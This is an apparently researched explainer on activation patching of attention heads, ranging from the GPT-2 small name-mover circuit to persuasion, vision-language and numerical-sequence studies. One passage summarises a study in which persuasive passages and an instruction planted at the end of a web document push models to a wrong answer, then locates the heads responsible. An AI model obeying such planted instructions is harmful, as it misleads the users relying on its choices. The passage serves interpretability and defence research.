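A last-token-only sweep of outputs would therefore find the middle and late heads but none of the early ones. It would show heads in layers 7 and 8 passing on which name is repeated, but not the earlier heads that detect the repetition. A last-token-only sweep of patterns would miss the middle heads as well as the early ones, and an experimenter might conclude that the late heads choose the name by themselves.

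### How the circuit paper found the heads

In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the circuit differently. They ran the model on the normal prompt and replaced activations with ones from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no single answer was right. An example is "When Anna and Paul went to the shops, Peter gave the bag to". Their main method, path patching, measures the effect of one head through one connection to a chosen receiver, such as a later head's queries.

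1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the normal prompt again, giving the sending head its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its normal output. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the activation that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the normal prompt once more, replace only the receiver's activation with the saved one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

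Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route to the receiver that passes through another head, whereas an ordinary output patch includes those routes.

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. At the last token, path patching from L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching from L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it. The first three, which they call name mover heads, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, they passed the residual stream at a name directly through each head's value and output matrices and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers, write in the opposite direction to the names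 they attend to.

They next looked for heads that change the name movers' queries and found four, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) attend from the last token to the repeated name with an average weight of 0.51. Their output makes the name movers attend less to the subject and so more to the other name.

Path patching into the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads showed that their values mattered most. Two kinds of head supply those values. Duplicate token heads, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the repeated name to its first occurrence, while induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, attend to the token after that occurrence. The induction heads depend on two previous token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, which record at each token which token came before it.

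All ten heads that the notebook names are in this circuit, and the two analyses agree about which part of each head matters. Wang and colleagues trace the S-inhibition heads through their values and the name movers through their queries, which set the attention pattern. This agreement has some value because the methods differ in direction, in source prompts and in what they replace. But it isn't an independent discovery, because Nanda acknowledges in the notebook that he knew the published circuit.

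The published circuit has 26 heads, so the notebook's list leaves out 16. Eight of these are backup name movers, which take over when the experimenter removes the main name movers. Another two are the name movers L9H6 and L10H0. L9H6 stands out, however, in the notebook's separate calculation of each head's direct contribution to the logits.

The previous token heads L2H2 and L4H11 are missing for a more basic reason. They contribute to this circuit in the first clause, before the prompts differ, so no patch between these prompts can reveal their effect. Yet removing both from the circuit lowers its logit difference from about 3.1 to 1.31.

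The published circuit is also an imperfect standard. When Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads active and replaced all others with averages, the model retained 87% of its logit difference. But when they searched for weak points, they found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. In the worst case, the gap between the two logit differences was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

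### Does L9H9 account for the answer?

In the TransformerLens notebook, L9H9 directly contributes 2.99 to a total logit difference of 3.55. The ratio is misleading as a share because the total includes large negative contributions from heads such as L10H7, so it is weaker support for a dominant-head explanation than it appears. It also doesn't explain what makes L9H9 attend to the right name.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from a prompt in which the other name is repeated, the same change as in the notebook's pairs. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, an almost complete reversal. L9H9 does much of the copying at the end, but the name it copies depends on the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so L9H9 could be said to "account for" only this last step.

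### How the prompt pair decides between pattern and values

The notebook's finding that L9H9 matters through its pattern depends on the prompts. L9H9 copies a name from the first clause, and both prompts have the same names there, so the experiment never varies the names available to copy.

Nanda describes a name mover's attention as combining information from the query about which name is repeated with information from the keys about where each name appears. In the notebook's prompt pairs, only the repeated name changes, so restoring the query is enough. If the corrupted prompt contained different names, a patch that carried over "John is repeated" would be compared with keys for other names and could fail, even though it patched the right activation.

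The table compares three possible corrupted prompts for the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The entries follow from the roles that Wang and colleagues assign to the heads.

| Corrupted prompt | Answer | What changes in L8H6 | What changes in L9H9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave … | John | its value at the repeated name | its pattern |
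| When Mary and John …, John gave … | Mary | the part of that value giving the first copy's position | its pattern and the values it reads, with little net change in output |
| When John and Anna …, John gave … | Anna | almost nothing | the values it reads |

The third prompt changes "Mary" to "Anna", as suggested earlier. L9H9 would then affect the output through its values, and the middle heads would show no effect. With the second prompt, both runs give the same answer, so the denominator of the recovery formula is close to zero and the experimenter has to report raw logit differences.

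Wang and colleagues ran that second comparison on the S-inhibition heads, patching in the heads' outputs from sentences where the two names in the first clause were swapped. Each sentence on its own leads to the same correct answer, but mixing them gave a logit difference of −0.99, in favour of the wrong name. The patched signal directed the name movers away from the position that held the correct name in the input sentence.

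By combining changes of position and changes of name, they separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the patched output points to the original position of the subject's first mention and −1 if it points to the other name's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original subject's name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The formula fits the six tested combinations with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Replacing the names with random new ones but keeping their positions lowered the logit difference only to 2.45, so an experimenter who changed only the names would have greatly underestimated how much these heads matter.

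The contrast is sharper for the early heads. When the patched outputs came from sentences with a changed position signal, patching the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. With the same heads and type of patch, but sentences that had a different repeated name at the same position, the figure was below 8%. The early heads pass on the position of the repeated name's first copy, so their effect is hard to detect with a prompt pair that keeps that position fixed.

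### Four pairs and one small model

Eight prompts are a small sample, and they form only four independent pairs because each prompt is also its partner's corrupted version. All eight share one sentence form, in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. The logit difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across the prompts, so an average recovery could hide large differences between them. Nanda recommends using many more prompts. Wang and colleagues used fifteen templates, both orders of the names in the first clause, and a list of 100 first names.

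GPT-2 small also ranks the right name higher on all eight prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts on which the model succeeds and fails, gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%. The notebook's sweep cannot show whether the same heads behave differently when the model gets the answer wrong.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can change what the heads do. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of both names. On such prompts, both their attention patterns and their values could matter, so the label "value head" applies to sentences with one repeated name.

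The roles may not transfer to other models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the logits, but some of those heads don't attend to the two names.

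## Output, pattern, query, key and value patches in larger models

On at least one kind of sentence, some heads in GPT-2 small affect the output through their attention patterns and others through their values. Experiments on larger models often use multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter and the candidates are at known token positions. Much like a name mover, a head that helps choose the letter attends to one of several candidates and copies something from it.

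### Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined such heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They studied how Chinchilla finds the matching letter once it has identified the correct answer text. Activation patching, inspecting attention patterns and calculating each component's direct contribution to the logits all still worked at this size. The researchers used these methods together to identify a small set of heads and MLPs.

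Some of these are "correct letter" heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* describes them as attending from the final token to the label of the right option, such as "B", and copying that letter to the output. Lieberum and colleagues then compressed these heads' queries, keys and values separately into much smaller subspaces, which discards most of the directions in which the vectors can vary. The heads performed as well as before on ordinary questions.

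The directions that remained in the queries and keys seemed to at least partly represent a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, a head finds the "B" by matching a query for the second item with the key of the second label. But when the experimenters also used randomised labels, this explained only part of the heads' behaviour. An explanation of a head's queries and keys can therefore fit one set of prompts well and still be incomplete.

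The correct letter heads get their queries partly from other heads, which attend to the end of the correct answer's text. The Chinchilla study identified several of these "content gatherers" but did not determine how they find the correct answer.

### A persuasive passage and a leading head

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* studies a similar problem in four smaller models. It investigates why a model that answers a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer after reading an argument for it. The main test has 489 questions with four options each. Each question has nine short passages that argue for one particular wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. The clean prompt has a neutral sentence in place of the passage, and the text after it, including the list of options, is the same in both prompts. Llama-3 8B gave a wrong answer with the passage in 46.65% of the pairs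 it answered correctly without it, and OLMo-2 7B did so in 63.40%.

A second task imitates a search engine. The model has to choose the best of four web documents, and in the corrupted prompt one document ends with an instruction to choose it.

For patching, the experimenters kept only pairs where the passage or instruction changed the answer and the winning option led by at least 0.10 in probability both before and after. On the factual questions, they also required all four models to answer the clean version correctly and the model being patched to switch to the intended wrong option. This left 277 pairs from 64 questions for Llama-3. The results therefore cover only successful persuasion. The score is the average rise in the probability of the clean answer, in percentage points, not a recovery.

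In Llama-3, replacing the output of L17H24 with its clean output raised the correct option's probability by 47.28 points on average, compared with 12.00 for the next head, L30H27. Gemma-3 12B and OLMo-2 also each have one head far ahead of the rest on the factual questions. In Gemma, L29H11 scored 65.72 and the next head 12.46, and in OLMo, L18H19 scored 36.42 and the next head 11.42. Qwen3 4B has two strong heads, L24H31 and L24H29, at about 36 and 28 points, and a third at 22. The paper calls Qwen's top two heads and the top head in each of the other three models the decision heads.

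On the search task, L17H24 still leads in Llama, scoring 32.19 against 12.24 for the next head, and L18H19 still leads in OLMo, with 21.17 against 7.67. In Gemma, L28H6 scored 32.60 and L29H11 scored 27.57, but their confidence intervals overlap. In Qwen, the top six heads all scored between 10.6 and 14.4. Judged only by the lead over the next head, one head dominates on both tasks in Llama and OLMo, on one task in Gemma, and on neither in Qwen.

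Single-head scores can also be misleading in Qwen when the metric is a probability. Patching L24H29 and L24H31 together raised the correct option's probability by 79.69 points on the factual questions, while their separate effects add up to 64. On the search task, the joint effect was 47.63 points, about twice the sum of the separate effects. When the wrong option is far ahead, patching a single head can close much of the logit gap but barely change the probability.

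### Restoring only where the head attends

The experimenters next restored each decision head's clean attention pattern while keeping its value vectors from the corrupted run. For L17H24, this raised the correct option's probability by 42.10 points, or 89% of the effect of patching the whole output. The table compares the two patches for all five heads. Its output figures come from repeating the output patch at the final prompt token, and they match the original sweep to within 0.2 points for the heads in Llama, Gemma and OLMo.

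| Head | Questions: output | Questions: pattern | Pattern as share of output | Search: output | Search: pattern | Pattern as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 L17H24 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 89% | 32.1 | 31.9 | 99% |
| Gemma-3 L29H11 | 65.9 | 56.9 | 86% | 27.5 | 22.9 | 83% |
| OLMo-2 L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% | 21.1 | 21.3 | 101% |
| Qwen3 L24H31 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 78% | 10.3 | 10.5 | 102% |
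| Qwen3 L24H29 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 71% | 13.9 | 13.4 | 97% |

This is better evidence for an effect of attention than the pattern sweep in GPT-2 small could provide, because the value vectors that L9H9 reads in that sweep were identical in both runs. Here, the persuasive passage comes before the options, so it can change the value vector at every option. If persuasion worked by corrupting the content stored at the correct option, making the head attend to that option again would only retrieve the corrupted content. Doing so restored most of the effect, so the correct option's content must have remained largely intact after the passage, and the head had mostly stopped reading it.

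Three directions account for 84.54% of the variation in the output of head L17H24 across prompts. Within these directions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option letter, and successful persuasion moves the output from one cluster to another. Patching only these three directions raised the correct option's probability by 50.41 points, slightly more than patching the full output did. Patching all the other directions had almost no effect (−0.36 points). The value vectors at the options already have this four-cluster structure, and the head's value and output matrices largely preserve it.

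The pattern accounts for less of the effect in OLMo and Qwen on the factual questions, at about three quarters of the output effect. The remainder could come from changed values, from the interaction term in the three-term identity, or from attention to tokens outside the patched span. Some of it also comes from measuring the effect in probabilities, since the shares are higher in logits, between 79% and 95%. A value patch on the same heads would help separate these causes.

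### How the attention rows line up

A persuasive passage is usually longer than the neutral sentence it replaces, so the attention rows in the two runs have different lengths and the experimenters couldn't copy a whole row. For the factual questions, they instead patched the attention weights on the list of options. For the search task, they also patched the weights on the documents.

The paper's description of this patch doesn't mention rescaling, so it is unclear whether the patched attention weights still sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the options in the clean run but only 0.5 in the corrupted run. Copying the clean weights for the options without changing the others would give a row that sums to 1.3. The head would then attend to the right option more strongly, but it would also write a larger output than it normally can. The search task has a further complication,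 because the inserted instruction lengthens one of the documents whose weights the patch replaces.

A later experiment in the same study removes most of this doubt. It uses passages that never name the wrong answer, replacing "Herodotus", for example, with "the Father of History". The experimenters checked that the tokens in the option list matched exactly in every pair. They then copied only the relative attention weights within the list, rescaling them to keep the list's total attention from the corrupted run. They applied both this patch and the output patch to every head in all four models, only at the final prompt token.

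| Head | Recovery, output | Rank | Recovery, weights within the list | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 L17H24 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 L29H11 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 L18H19 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Qwen3 L24H29 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Qwen3 L24H31 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.29 | 1 |

These recoveries are measured with the correct option's probability instead of a logit difference. In both Llama and Gemma, a single head recovers more than half of the gap under both patches and ranks first in both sweeps. OLMo's leading head recovers just under half when only its attention within the list is restored, and neither Qwen head reaches half under either patch.

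The longer passage also moves the options to later positions, which could affect attention through the position encoding. The experimenters tested this by recalculating the decision heads' attention without the encoding. The most-attended option stayed the same in at least 94% of prompts for every head and task, so the shift in position probably explains little of the change in attention.

### From the pattern to the keys

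A pattern patch doesn't show whether the passage changed the query at the final token or the keys at the options. To separate these effects, the experimenters approximated each attention score as the product of a number computed from the query, a number computed from the key, and a coupling factor. The query's number was positive on every test prompt and is the same for all the options, so it can sharpen or flatten the head's attention but can't change which option gets the most. Under this approximation, the passage must change which option the head attends to most by changing the keys.

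They tested the idea by removing the relevant direction from all the keys a decision head reads, then adding it back strongly at the line break after one chosen option. The edit changed only the decision heads' attention at the final token. They chose each option in turn, so an edit with no effect would score 25%. On the factual questions, Llama gave the chosen option in 55.71% of cases, Gemma in 75.89%, OLMo in 87.74%, and Qwen, with both of its heads edited, in 89.52%.

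The edit was eight times the direction's usual variation, so it shows that the keys can control the answer, but not that a persuasive passage changes them by this much. As a control, the experimenters steered the head's values at the same line break, and the score stayed at 25%. That is weak evidence against a role for the values, because the experimenters had chosen the direction for how well it reproduced attention scores.

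Training gave a similar result. A small learned correction to the decision heads' keys raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12.30 to 41.27 points on held-out questions, while the same kind of correction to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

The decision heads also respond to legitimate evidence. The experimenters used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people, in which an added sentence changes the correct answer from "cannot be determined" to a definite one. They copied head outputs at the final token from the prompt with the sentence into the prompt without it. L17H24 and L29H11 again ranked first in their models, and patching them produced the definite answer in 44.6% and 47.4% of cases. OLMo's L18H19 came second to its neighbour L18H18. In Qwen, L24H29 ranked first, but patching it changed only 6.0% of answers. It did reduce the average lead of "cannot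 be determined" from 22.80 logits to 11.51. These heads appear to select options in general, and persuasion is one thing that can change their selection.

### Freezing and replaying the patterns

Something between the passage and the decision heads must change the keys. To find it, the experimenters replaced the name of the wrong answer in the passage with a vague phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only the edited passages that no longer misled the model. Then they copied the output of one attention layer at a time, at the option-list tokens, from the original prompt into the anonymised one and vice versa. The largest effects generally came several layers before the decision heads.

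Such a patch could reach the answer by many routes. Two further experiments test whether it acts by changing where the decision heads attend.

In the first, which the paper calls freezing, the experimenters apply the upstream patch but keep the decision heads' attention patterns as they were without it. If the effect disappears, it depended on the change in those patterns. In the second, called replay, they record the patterns that the upstream patch produces and copy them into a fresh run without the upstream patch. If the effect reappears, the change in the patterns was enough to produce it.

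| Run | Decision heads' pattern | Values they read |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | original | original |
| Upstream patch | changed | changed |
| Freezing | original | changed |
| Replay | changed | original |

Both tests replace complete attention rows, but only at the final token. They avoid the alignment problem because the recorded rows come from the same prompt as the patched run.

Freezing the decision heads' patterns suppressed the effect of the upstream patches, and replaying them reproduced much of it, in both patching directions. The paper plots these results by layer but gives no percentages, so we can't calculate what share of the effect the patterns account for. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, the experimenters also tested a few other middle-layer heads, chosen by hand for their high scores in the output sweep. These heads generally had less effect on their own, but including them usually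 strengthened both the suppression and the reproduction. So the decision heads' attention is an important route to the answer, but probably not the only one.

Each result applies only to the upstream patch being tested. Freezing shows that the change in attention was necessary for that patch to have its effect, but not that persuasion always depends on such a change. Freezing also removes the interaction between patterns and values along with the effect of the pattern, while replay reproduces only the effect of the new pattern on the old values. If the interaction is large, freezing can remove much more than replay restores, even when both tests work as intended.

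The experimenters used the same prompts to study how much happens before the decision heads. In each model, they selected eight earlier heads that attend to the passage and patched the heads' outputs together at the option tokens.

| Model | Share of the gap closed, original into anonymised | Share of the gap closed, anonymised into original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
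| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

In Llama, these eight heads can move the answer about as far as L17H24, although on a different set of prompt pairs. L17H24 selects the option, but earlier heads influence which one. In Gemma, the result depends heavily on the direction of patching. Its eight heads contribute a good deal to persuasion when the wrong answer's name is present, but copying their outputs into the anonymised prompt rarely persuades the model.

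### What a fixed pattern leaves unexplained

The persuasion study freezes attention as a test, but some methods keep it fixed throughout. One is the attribution graph, a diagram of how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the output. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". Holding the attention patterns fixed makes one feature's influence on another linear, and therefore easy to calculate.

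*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes what this leaves out, using examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and the model continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The link is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another, or which heads carried the information.

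The reason is visible in the formula for a single link. Let a source feature at token $j$ have direction $f_s$ and strength $a_s$, and let a target feature at token $i$ have direction $f_t$ and strength $a_t$. Head $h$ then contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(f_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h f_s\right) A_{ij}^h$$

The calculation treats the attention weight $A_{ij}^h$ only as a fixed multiplier, so it can trace what the head moves but leaves out the queries and keys that produced the weight. For L9H9 in GPT-2 small, this analysis would show that the head copies "Mary" but not why it attends to "Mary" instead of "John".

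Kamath and colleagues also break down the attention scores. Queries and keys are linear in the residual stream, so if the residual stream at each token is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the destination token and one from the source token. They list the largest pairs and record each head's contribution to each link. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", in the selected heads only, stopped the model from repeating the name.

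Another example shows that fixing the attention pattern can hide the main step of a computation. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. On both prompts, the features that lead to the verdict receive broadly similar input from the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and the other when it doesn't. The comparison takes place in the queries and keys, so a graph that fixes the patterns and adds up the heads omits it. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that feed these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer to "No".

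In their multiple-choice example, the keys distinguish the options, as in the persuasion result, although the two studies used different models and methods. The heads that find the right option respond to "correct answer" features in the keys at that option's tokens. The query mostly supplies a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which is stronger in a multiple-choice setting. Changing the features in the keys changed the answer.

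The method explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't fully account for how a higher score for one token reduces a head's attention to the others. The evidence comes from individual prompts, without success rates over a larger set. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the prediction. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop doing so. If so, an ordinary patch, which lets later heads respond, can make a head look less important than it is.

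### A different letter for each kind of information

The persuasion study mostly measures how far a patch moves the model towards one answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* instead builds its prompts so that each kind of information a patch could carry leads to a different answer. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has to name the letter inside one shape in a four-panel strip. The two tables below show an invented pair of such prompts. The experimenters copy activations from the source run into the target run.

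| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, asked for the star | star, B | heart, F | circle, H | square, M |
| Target, asked for the heart | circle, R | square, S | star, U | heart, W |

| What the patch carries over | What the target run should do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | find its own heart | W |
| The source's answer | repeat the source's letter | B |
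| The source's pointer, "panel 1" | read panel 1 of its own image | R |
| The source's request, "star" | find the star in its own image | U |
| The source's layout | look where the source has its heart | S |

The two text prompts differ only in the word for the shape, so their tokens line up. The first set of patches is applied at that word. The experimenters used one set of prompt pairs to choose groups of heads and measured the results on 500 other pairs, running each pair in both directions.

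| Patched at the word for the shape | Heads | Information carried over | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 16 | pointer | 85.9% |
| Queries | 8 | request | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image tokens | 8 | layout | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | 10 | pointer | 95.0% |
| Values of the image tokens | 16 | nothing relevant | 95.4% |

Patching the outputs, queries or keys of random groups of heads from the same layers gave the predicted letter in at most 0.1% of cases. The paper calls the 16 heads in the first and last rows binding heads. These heads match their queries with the image keys to produce a pointer to a panel, which they write into the residual stream.

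A conventional recovery score would hide most of this. In the invented pair, it would compare the logit of the source's answer, B, with that of the target's own answer, W. Patching the outputs, queries or keys would lower the logit of W, so all three patches could receive a similar positive score, as could a patch that merely damaged the model. The five possible letters distinguish these cases and also separate a pointer from a copied answer. Using the same image in both runs would make a pointer and a copied answer impossible to separate, because following the source's pointer would lead to the source's own letter.

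The persuasion study lists the options in the same order in both prompts, so its patches have a similar limitation. When patching in a clean output restores answer B, that output could carry either "option B" or the content of the correct answer, and the restored probability would be the same in both cases. The argument that it carries "option B" therefore depends on the study's separate analysis of the clusters in the head's output. Patching from a source prompt with the options in a different order would test this directly.

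When the binding heads read the source's image values, the answer hardly ever changes, but this doesn't mean the values are irrelevant. The heads still attend to the panel they selected in the target image, and the information they take from it is apparently its location. Panel 4 is in the same place in both images, so replacing its value doesn't change the pointer.

For each patch, the experimenters chose the smallest group of heads that produced the predicted letter in at least 80% of cases on a validation set. Several results just above 80% are therefore expected, and the percentages don't measure the relative importance of queries, keys and outputs. The experimenters also don't claim that a single head dominates.

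Patching the queries gave the least clean result. In 8.1% of cases, it made the model read the source's location instead of finding the source's shape. The pointer forms over several layers, so the queries of some later heads already contain part of it. When the experimenters ranked heads by how much more their queries carried the request than the pointer, they needed 128 heads to pass the 80% rule. That larger group carried the request in 94.5% of cases and the pointer in none.

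The same groups of heads also worked for other requests without a new search. Patching the binding heads' outputs carried over the pointer in 96.9% of cases when the question named a colour instead of a shape, and in the same percentage when it named a drawn object, such as a cat.

### Heads that work through their values

The binding heads write the pointer at the word for the shape, but the model answers after a later token, the colon in "Answer:". A second group of 16 heads, the relay heads, brings the pointer to that colon. Patching the values these heads read from earlier tokens, while leaving their queries and keys unchanged, transferred the source's pointer in 87.5% of cases.

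This contrast with the binding heads arises because the relay heads can read from the same word position in both prompts, but the binding heads have written a different pointer there. The relay heads' attention can stay the same while the content they read changes, as happens with the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Patching the attention pattern would therefore be a poor way to find the relay heads.

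The experimenters tested this route much as the persuasion study tested the decision heads' attention, but they exchanged values instead of patterns. They patched the binding heads' outputs in one copy of the target run. In a second, otherwise unpatched copy, they gave only the relay heads the altered values at the word for the shape. The model followed the source's pointer in 89.0% of cases, so those values were sufficient. Then they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads the original values. The target's own answer returned in 99.8% of cases, so the patch's effect depended on this route.

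At the colon, 32 "gaze heads" use the pointer to read the letter. Patching their queries switched the target run to the panel chosen in the source run in 74.0% of cases. Patching their image values made the model answer with the letter in the source image at the panel chosen in the target run (M in the invented pair) in 93.7% of cases. The same kind of value patch had almost no effect on the binding heads, because those heads take a location from the image rather than the letter.

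Earlier work had identified gaze heads in this model by observing where heads attend while the model describes comic panels. The top 100 of these heads had less effect than the 32 chosen by patching. Replacing the queries of the 100 heads moved the answer in 64.2% of cases, and replacing their image values moved it in 50.0%. Patching results thus indicate a head's influence on this task more reliably than its attention to the right part of the image does.

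When the experimenters blocked the 32 gaze heads' attention to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the word for the shape and the colon. Blocking those tokens as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%. Patching the gaze heads can therefore redirect the answer even though the model can usually answer correctly without them.

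## Patches restricted to the last token or to other positions

The vision-language study patches binding heads and gaze heads at different tokens because the two types of head write at different tokens. Other studies patch every head at one fixed position, usually the last token of the prompt.

### Why the last token

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so a head that writes to another position can affect the answer only through later heads. Bianco and Shiller (2026) give this as their reason for focusing on the final token in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*.

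Two other studies suggest that much of the effect arises at the last token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes at each token, and found that 64–74% of the total was at the prediction position, depending on the model. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) patched heads at several places in prompts that ask a model to judge search results. More heads had an effect at the last token than elsewhere, and their effects were stronger, but the strongest head, L14H24, scored only 0.1242.

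Patching one position also saves computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each head separately at every token of a 59-token prompt takes 60,416 patched runs, compared with 1,024 at the last token alone. Patching a head at all tokens at once also takes one run per head, but each run has to recompute the earlier tokens. A last-token patch leaves those tokens unchanged, so the software can reuse their stored keys and values.

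The third reason is that prompts of different lengths all have a last token, while their other tokens may not line up. This problem also affects methods that don't patch heads. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps token positions separate only when all prompts follow one template, and otherwise adds up each feature's effects over the whole prompt.

### Single heads at the end of a number sequence

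Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, patch single heads at the last token to study how the model continues a list of numbers. Each prompt contains 29 numbers, each followed by a comma. No number appears twice, but the differences between neighbours start to repeat in the same order a little after the middle of the list. One list includes 411, 417, 409 and ends with 444, 450. The last difference is 6, and the earlier 6 was followed by −8, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442.

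The corrupted prompt is 29 copies of the number 100. The experimenters copy one head's output at the final comma from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how much the probability of 92 rises, since 92 is 100 plus the clean prompt's difference of −8. A head that carried the clean prompt's finished answer, 442, would score close to zero, so a high score suggests that the head supplies the difference.

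Chowdhury and colleagues don't name the leading heads or give the effect size of any head. They use the effects only to score tokens, multiplying a head's effect by how strongly it reads from each token (its attention weight times the length of the value vector) and averaging the result over 100 sequences. The five highest-scoring tokens are the last number (450 in the example), the number where the repetition starts, the number reached by the difference to be copied (409), and the numbers just before 450 and 409 (444 and 417). The ranking shows where the effective heads attend, but not which of these tokens the effect depends on. A head that attends to both 417 and 409 counts toward both scores, even if only 409 matters.

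The study reports no all-token patches of single heads either, but another of its experiments suggests what such patches could add. The experimenters patched the hidden state at one earlier token at a time, together with the queries at the final comma, so that the model would search for a difference to copy. The effect was concentrated at 409 and began at layer 14. A linear readout could already recover the difference from the hidden state at that token after layer 7. Only attention moves information between tokens, so at least one earlier head must have brought information about 417 to the position of 409. A last-token patch can't detect that head's contribution, because it occurs 31 tokens before the end of the prompt.

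The results also come only from sequences that the model continued exactly right. Over 10,000 sequences, its average error was 4.27. A model that repeated the last number would be off by about 5, since the differences are whole numbers between −9 and 9, excluding zero. The mechanism may therefore describe only the model's successes, not its usual behaviour on this task.

### Pain, pleasure and steps of one sixteenth

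Bianco and Shiller give figures for single heads. Gemma-2-9B-it has to choose 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 will cause pain, and others that choosing 2 will bring pleasure. They measure the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which they call the margin and which is 1.25 without patching. At the last token in layer 14, they replace activations with their average over either the pleasure prompts or the pain prompts, and report the resulting margin for each.

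| Replaced at the last token, layer 14 | Margin, pleasure | Margin, pain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 or head 1 alone | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0 |
| Head 2 or head 3 alone | 1.250 | 1.188 | 0.063 |
| Heads 1, 2 and 3 together | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0 |
| All 16 heads | 1.375 | 1.188 | 0.188 |
| Whole attention output | 1.313 | 1.250 | 0.063 |

Bianco and Shiller conclude that the effect is distributed over several heads and that head 2 contributes most clearly. But every margin in the table is a multiple of 1/16, apart from rounding. Each single-head effect is zero or one step of that size, and the effect of all 16 heads together is three steps.

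Limited numerical precision would explain this pattern. Many experimenters run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent values between 8 and 16 only in steps of 1/16. Differences between logits of that size would be multiples of 1/16. Bianco and Shiller don't state which format they used, so this is an inference. An average over many prompts would normally fall between the steps, but they acknowledge that their prompt sets were small. One of their steering analyses has 38 data points for 19 steering strengths, which would fit two prompts.

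If the logits were rounded to the nearest 1/16, each could be off by up to 1/32. An entry in the last column combines four logits, so with one prompt per condition it could be off by up to 0.125. Rounding alone could therefore produce the scores of heads 2 and 3. It would also explain why patching heads 1–3 together has no effect, although real effects of heads 2 and 3 could cancel when combined. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit precision would show whether the effects are real.

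*HydraHead* (2026) describes the same problem in another model. It computes head scores in fp16, a 16-bit format that is more precise than bfloat16 for values of this size, because bfloat16 can make the scores of clearly different heads indistinguishable. Coarse precision matters less when effects are large and averaged over many prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses bfloat16, but its leading head changes a logit difference by up to 9, averaged over as many as 200 prompt pairs.

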